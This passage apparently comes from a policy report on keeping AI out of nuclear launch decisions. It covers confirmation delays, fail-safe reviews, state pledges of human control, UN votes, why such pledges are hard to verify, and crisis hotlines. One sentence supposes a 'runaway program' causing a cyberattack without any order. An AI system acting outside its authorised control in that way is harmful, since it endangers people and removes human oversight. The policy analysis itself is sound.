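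Participants in the 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that people who relied on machines would lose the ability to judge for themselves, and might panic if the software failed. Officers in the separate channel would therefore need to assess real missile tests regularly. Otherwise, they would probably be out of practice when the software was wrong.

The Federation of American Scientists also recommends firebreaks, which would stop software introduced for a support task from gradually taking on a more dangerous one. For example, a program the military bought to summarise maintenance reports could not start summarising missile warnings without new tests and a new policy decision.

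### Putting "wait" on the list

The easiest change would be to add an explicit option to wait. Winnefeld thought the belief that a president must either launch at once or do nothing made both kinds of mistake more likely. In Weiner's survey, more people declined to launch when waiting was listed as an option, which supports adding it.

The option needs enough detail for the president to weigh it against the strikes listed beside it. A useful entry might include the facts that a radar report is due in four minutes, that the land-based missiles could still launch after it arrived, and that the submarines are safe. A bare line at the bottom of the page would be easy to ignore. The same applies to menus that software writes. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) fears that such menus will leave out creative solutions that a person might think of.

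Chambers and colleagues advise that emergency conferences should not pressure the president to decide. They also suggest developing more non-nuclear strike options, so that waiting is not the only alternative to using a nuclear weapon. These options could help after a limited nuclear attack, but an opponent might mistake a conventional missile in flight for a nuclear one.

### Independent fail-safe reviews

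A fail-safe review is a regular, independent examination of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. It can show whether other procedures add time during an alarm, though it adds none itself. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately.

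The repairs NORAD made after the false alarms of June 1980 show how useful a thorough examination can be. For systems that use AI, the Federation of American Scientists recommends testing the people and the software together under realistic conditions. Officers and software that each perform well alone may still fail together if the officers trust the software at the wrong moments.

Some proposals would set a numerical limit on risk, such as the maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch proposed in a War on the Rocks commentary. If the limit were one in 10,000 a year, a country would need about 30,000 years without an accidental launch to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that its system met the limit. Reviewers would have to rely on models instead, and the estimates by Barrett and colleagues ranged widely, from 0.02% to 7% a year. A numerical limit could still help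 reviewers compare two designs under the same assumptions.

The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* project plans to draw up a list of specific safeguards and test them in tabletop games. Shanahan considers such games crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can reproduce the whole command system in a real crisis. A review can also fail if officials classify its findings and nobody outside the military checks whether the problems were fixed. Kimball therefore wants independent audits and regular reports from the nuclear-armed states on their use of AI.

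### Objections to delay

The United States could lose its land-based missiles during a delay. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* argues for keeping them on alert and ready to launch under attack, so that the force survives and Russia has less reason to strike it. The main counterargument is that the United States could still retaliate with its surviving submarines. In the earlier threshold calculation, a leader with submarines safely at sea had to be 99% sure of an attack before a prompt launch was worthwhile, so such a country would lose little from a delay that stopped launches on weaker evidence. If a state would lose most of its arsenal, the threshold might be 67%, and the same delay could block a launch that the calculation justified.

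Some countries have less time to respond because their rivals are close by. Wellerstein doubts that the United States must always be ready to respond instantly, but warns against dismissing the need for speed between neighbours such as India and Pakistan. A ten-minute window would do little to help officers who have less than a minute to assess an incoming missile. Those governments could still adopt a much longer window for first use.

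An attack might also kill the president before the confirmation window closed. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time, and Winnefeld thought it would be very difficult to get a valid order from a successor. A delayed launch order addresses this objection. A confirmation window requires a successor who can take over quickly and a second-strike force that includes the mobile command posts and letters of instruction O'Brien suggested instead of automation.

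A third worry is that delay would weaken deterrence, because an enemy might expect a complicated procedure to end in confusion or indecision. But before striking, the enemy would also have to expect to destroy nearly everything that could retaliate. Suppose a country has five submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 50% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all five is only 3%. If AI improved the attacker's tracking enough to raise the chance for each submarine to 90%, the chance of destroying all five would be 59%. A ten-minute delay that hardly matters when submarines are hard to find could therefore matter a great deal if AI made them easier to track.

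Finally, an opponent could exploit the delay. It might time its attack to arrive before the delay ended, or jam the second sensor so that a real attack looked like a false alarm. The rule should therefore distinguish a working radar that detects nothing from one that is unable to detect an attack. If the president were deceived anyway, the country would lose its land-based missiles but could still retaliate from its submarines. Submarines help less if the opponent takes more risks in bargaining because the delay has made accidents less likely to lead to war.

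The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI may expose previously hidden forces, which would weaken all of these replies. AI could therefore make delay harder to accept even if every government kept it out of nuclear command. A state worried about this would probably have to strengthen the forces and communications that would survive an attack before its military would agree to wait.

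## Promises between states and how they could be checked

A government would accept a delay more readily if it expected its rivals to delay too. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons, but none has promised those people a set amount of time to decide. Outsiders also have no good way to check whether a government keeps its promises.

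### What governments have promised

The quotations in the table come from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The Russian quotation is an unofficial translation.

| State | Where the statement appears | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National report, May 2026 | "retain – in all cases – a human 'in the loop'" |
| Russia | National report, 2026 | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
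| China | White paper on arms control, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| France | Joint paper with the United States and Britain, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
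| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | Supports "retaining meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" |

Jensen and colleagues' list of committed states does not include Israel or North Korea. All seven statements are political, so a new government could drop its country's promise without breaking a treaty. The Biden administration made the American promise in 2022, and the Trump administration repeated it in 2026.

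The statements differ in scope. India's statement covers only the decision, while the American and French statements also cover "informing" the decision, which could include the analysis that reaches a president. Pakistan endorses "meaningful human control", a term that Russia wants to keep out of international agreements because it has no clear legal definition. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds little clarity about what states mean by any of these phrases.

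The Pentagon defined its terms for human control of weapons in 2012. A weapon with a human "in the loop" cannot attack until an operator has selected and authorised specific targets. A weapon with a human "on the loop" can act without approval, but a person can stop it. These definitions suit someone operating a weapon better than a president choosing from prepared plans.

American law adds less than it seems to. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states a policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's nuclear order. AI Frontiers lists the section among the laws and agreements that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions, but it is only a statement of policy and covers only the steps after the president has decided. A missile crew turning its keys would satisfy it, however the president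 had reached the decision.

### What "a human decides" leaves out

Suppose software reports an attack with 97% confidence. The president has 90 seconds to decide, sees no separate sensor data, and picks one of three strikes the software has drafted. A human made the decision, so it complies with the Indian statement and, once the crews turn their keys, with the policy in Section 1638. American officials could argue that it also complies with their own broader pledge, because an officer passed the software's assessment to the president.

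The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) similarly argued that none of the main international initiatives adequately addressed the risks of decision-support systems. A stronger promise would guarantee the president a minimum amount of time and some evidence that had not passed through the software. A confirmation window could provide both.

### At the United Nations

Mexico proposed the first UN resolution specifically about AI in nuclear command, according to Reaching Critical Will's disarmament newsletter, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

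In its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out AI that starts a decision to use nuclear weapons by itself, and to report voluntarily on how they apply these policies, "without prejudice to national security". The Assembly warns in the preamble of "shortened action and response windows" but does not ask for any minimum time. The resolution is not binding, despite the word "demands".

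Britain and France voted against the Assembly's text, even though it takes note of their own pledge. Their votes are not evidence that they plan to automate anything. The Assembly asked for human control over the whole command system and for published policies. This goes further than most of the national statements and may explain some of the opposition.

The same committee passed a broader resolution on military AI by 166 to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Kimball describes the informal talks that followed as inconclusive. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a weakened agreement, after opposition from the United States and Russia. Governments left open whether any future rules would be binding.

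The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-armed states, offered another chance to turn the national statements into a shared commitment. Its members meet every few years to review how well it is working, and the 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without a consensus document. According to Kimball, the five nuclear states forced the removal of passages that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations. The American and Russian promises in the table come from reports that each government wrote separately for this conference.

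At a conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to a different treaty, which bans nuclear weapons, called on the nine nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine had boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a research institute in Singapore, argues that the 2025 resolution still provides a platform for discussion. So far, most of the pressure there has come from states without nuclear weapons.

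### Washington and Beijing

In 2024, the United States asked China and Russia to match its promise of human control over the use of nuclear weapons, as Thubron reports in *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. Later that year, on 16 November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting but did not sign an agreement.

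New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the statement "low-hanging fruit". AI Frontiers similarly describes it as easy for the two leaders to make, because neither would have considered giving up the decision anyway. The promise is therefore likely to hold, but it probably changed little.

In September 2026, after another summit, the US government announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written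 statement released after the talks.

Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, adds that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to the Chinese account, AI should be "always under human control". The Chinese phrase refers to AI in general, and Bessent's version would also cover far more than nuclear weapons. But without a shared text, either government can later describe the agreement as it likes.

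### What outsiders can see

Compliance verification has to start from what satellites, radio receivers and public records reveal.

| Question about a rival | What outsiders can observe | What they usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| How ready are its forces? | Bombers on runways, mobile launchers leaving base, submarines leaving port | The state of missiles inside closed silos |
| Is a launch only a test? | Advance notice, number of missiles, flight path | The purpose of the launch before the path is clear |
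| How fast does it decide? | Timing of messages and launches in exercises | Whether people or software made the decision |
| Does it use AI in nuclear command? | Speeches, contracts, job advertisements | What the software does in a crisis |

Observers can sometimes tell when a state has announced a nuclear alert but done little to carry it out. Three days after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on what he called a special regime of combat duty. American officials looked for matching movements of those forces and said they had seen none.

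Exercises reveal much less about who decides. American intelligence tracked the rockets in the 1984 test of Perimeter, which seemed unremarkable. A state that wanted to hide its automation could also add a pause. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival has automated its launch decisions, then watches an exercise in which 15 minutes pass between alarm and launch. A system run by people might take that long in 90% of exercises, and an automated system with a deliberate pause might do so in 80%. The analyst's estimate would then fall only to 47%.

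Public records can help a little in checking such promises. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions. Because the military needs suppliers, this is some evidence that it isn't pursuing that use, but it is very unlikely to advertise its most secret project.

### Why inspectors can't settle it

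American and Russian inspectors used to count the warheads on each other's missiles under New START, a treaty that expired in early 2026. Crews put covers over the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without learning how they worked. Software has no equivalent of the cover, because an inspector has to study the very thing that the state wants to hide. To confirm that people really controlled a launch decision, inspectors would have to:

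1. Find every program that contributes to the decision, in a command system that may have hundreds of parts.
2. Confirm that the code they were reading was the code in use.
3. Test how it behaved during a simulated attack, since nobody can read the learned settings of a modern AI system like a list of rules.
4. Make sure that nobody installed a different version after they left.
5. Find out how often officers rejected the software's conclusions, and how long they took.

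No military is likely to let outside inspectors examine its warning software and command procedures. An inspector who learned which signals the software ignored could help a rival disguise an attack, and one who learned how authority passed to a successor could help the rival prevent a response. Even with complete access, inspectors could not be sure for long that a state was keeping its promise, because installing new software may take minutes, whereas building a missile silo takes months and is visible from space.

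*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) therefore advises governments to recognise how hard international limits on AI would be to verify, and to manage the risk through limits they impose on themselves. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, agree that there is no simple way to verify a promise of human control. Their alternative, the numerical risk limit mentioned earlier, would let each state choose its own technology. But a rival would find a probability even harder to check than a human approval, because it would need to see the calculation and the data behind it, and revealing these would expose the same secrets.

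### Partial measures

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on AI to a standing group of government experts, who would also discuss the dangers with them. Kimball also proposes technical talks on firebreaks to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Neither the reports nor the talks would prove that a state had told the truth, but talks could reveal before a crisis that two militaries meant different things by "human control".

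A government can also help a rival keep a promise that the government cannot check. In 1962 American officials publicly described the coded locks they were adding to nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. States could similarly share methods for testing warning software without revealing the software itself.

Limits on visible equipment are much easier to verify. Kimball suggests that the five nuclear states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty freeze their long-range launchers at current numbers, which he gives as fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia, an estimated 550 for China and about 96 for France and Britain together. States could verify most of the freeze with satellites and other remote intelligence. It would not limit the software, but Kimball hopes it would improve the conditions for talks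 that included AI.

Storing warheads away from their missiles would add more to decision time. Outsiders could watch the storage sites and the roads to the missile bases for signs that crews were preparing to launch. They would not need to know what software the state used, because no program could launch a warhead that was not on a missile. Hidden warheads would remain a problem, as they are for any arms agreement, and the arrangement could not cover submarines on patrol.

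### Do promises help if nobody can check them?

In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert and announced the withdrawal of most short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections, although American officials later accused Russia of not doing all it had promised. By contrast, the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention that banned such weapons but had no inspection system.

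A state could hide AI for nuclear command in ordinary buildings, just as it could hide a biological weapons program. But Soviet leaders wanted the biological weapons they had promised to give up. If AI Frontiers is right that no leader wants to give up the launch decision, leaders have less temptation to cheat on a promise about AI in nuclear command.

A promise of human control is also useful, even without inspections, against automatic systems that a state announces. A leader who tried to put pressure on an opponent by announcing an automatic response, as Lowther and McGiffin recommend, would break the promise in public. The promise would not help against a secret system like Perimeter.

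Saltini and Pan worry that promises like these create "a false sense of security", because governments may believe that keeping a human in the loop has dealt with the risk. An earlier nuclear promise had this effect. In 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could verify this, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes, but Clinton repeatedly told audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at American children. The agreement had a modest benefit, since an American missile launched by accident would now probably land in the ocean, but it gave leaders no extra time to judge a warning.

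The promises of human control seem worth keeping for similarly modest reasons. The main risk is that a government might treat a rival's promise as proof that the rival would be slow to fire, or treat its own promise as a reason not to examine the software used to advise its president.

### Asking the other side

During an alarm, a leader mainly needs to know whether the rival is attacking, and one way to find out is to ask the rival directly. The direct link that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet officers might otherwise have seen the flight as the start of an American intervention.

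Launch notices work in a similar way but arrive before the alarm. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the launch and impact areas. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving these notices. China gave the United States some advance notice when it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in 2024. India and Pakistan have exchanged notices of ballistic missile tests under a 2005 agreement, which does not cover cruise missiles like the one India fired by mistake in 2022.

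A notice is useful because officers can compare it with what their radar shows. It must also reach those officers, which did not happen in Russia in 1995.

Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone senior in Beijing. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The new channel for AI incidents could let one government explain that a runaway program, not an order, had caused a cyberattack, but only if the other government answers.

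An unanswered call can even make an attack seem more likely. In the earlier crisis example, an alarm meant a 50% chance of attack. Suppose a government that is not attacking answers the phone and says so 90% of the time, while an attacker answers and lies 50% of the time.

| Result of the call | Chance of attack |
|---|---|
| The rival denies attacking | 36% |
| Nobody answers | 83% |

An unanswered call is much weaker evidence of an attack if the rival seldom answers anyway. If a peaceful government answers 20% of calls and an attacker answers 10%, an unanswered call raises the chance of attack only from 50% to 53%. A hotline is therefore most informative between governments that use it routinely. A denial alone is weak evidence, because lying is easy. It becomes more convincing if the rival also does something visible that an attacker would avoid, such as keeping its bombers on the ground.

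CATALINK, proposed by the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, would connect the leaders of many states instead of two at a time. They would send short messages from a simple device, and the network would use several routes so that messages could still get through if a cyberattack or nuclear explosion disabled ordinary lines. The design would be public so that every government could check it for hidden weaknesses. It can be published because the device, unlike warning software, contains no secrets about anyone's forces. Encryption could show that a message came from a particular leader's device, which matters more now that AI can imitate a voice, but it could not show that the message was true.

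Sharing sensor data would give leaders better evidence than the other side's denial. At the end of 1999, when both governments feared that the date change to 2000 would disrupt their computers, Russian and American officers in Colorado monitored American warning data together. In 2000 Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would exchange such data. It never opened, partly because the two governments could not agree on taxes and liability.
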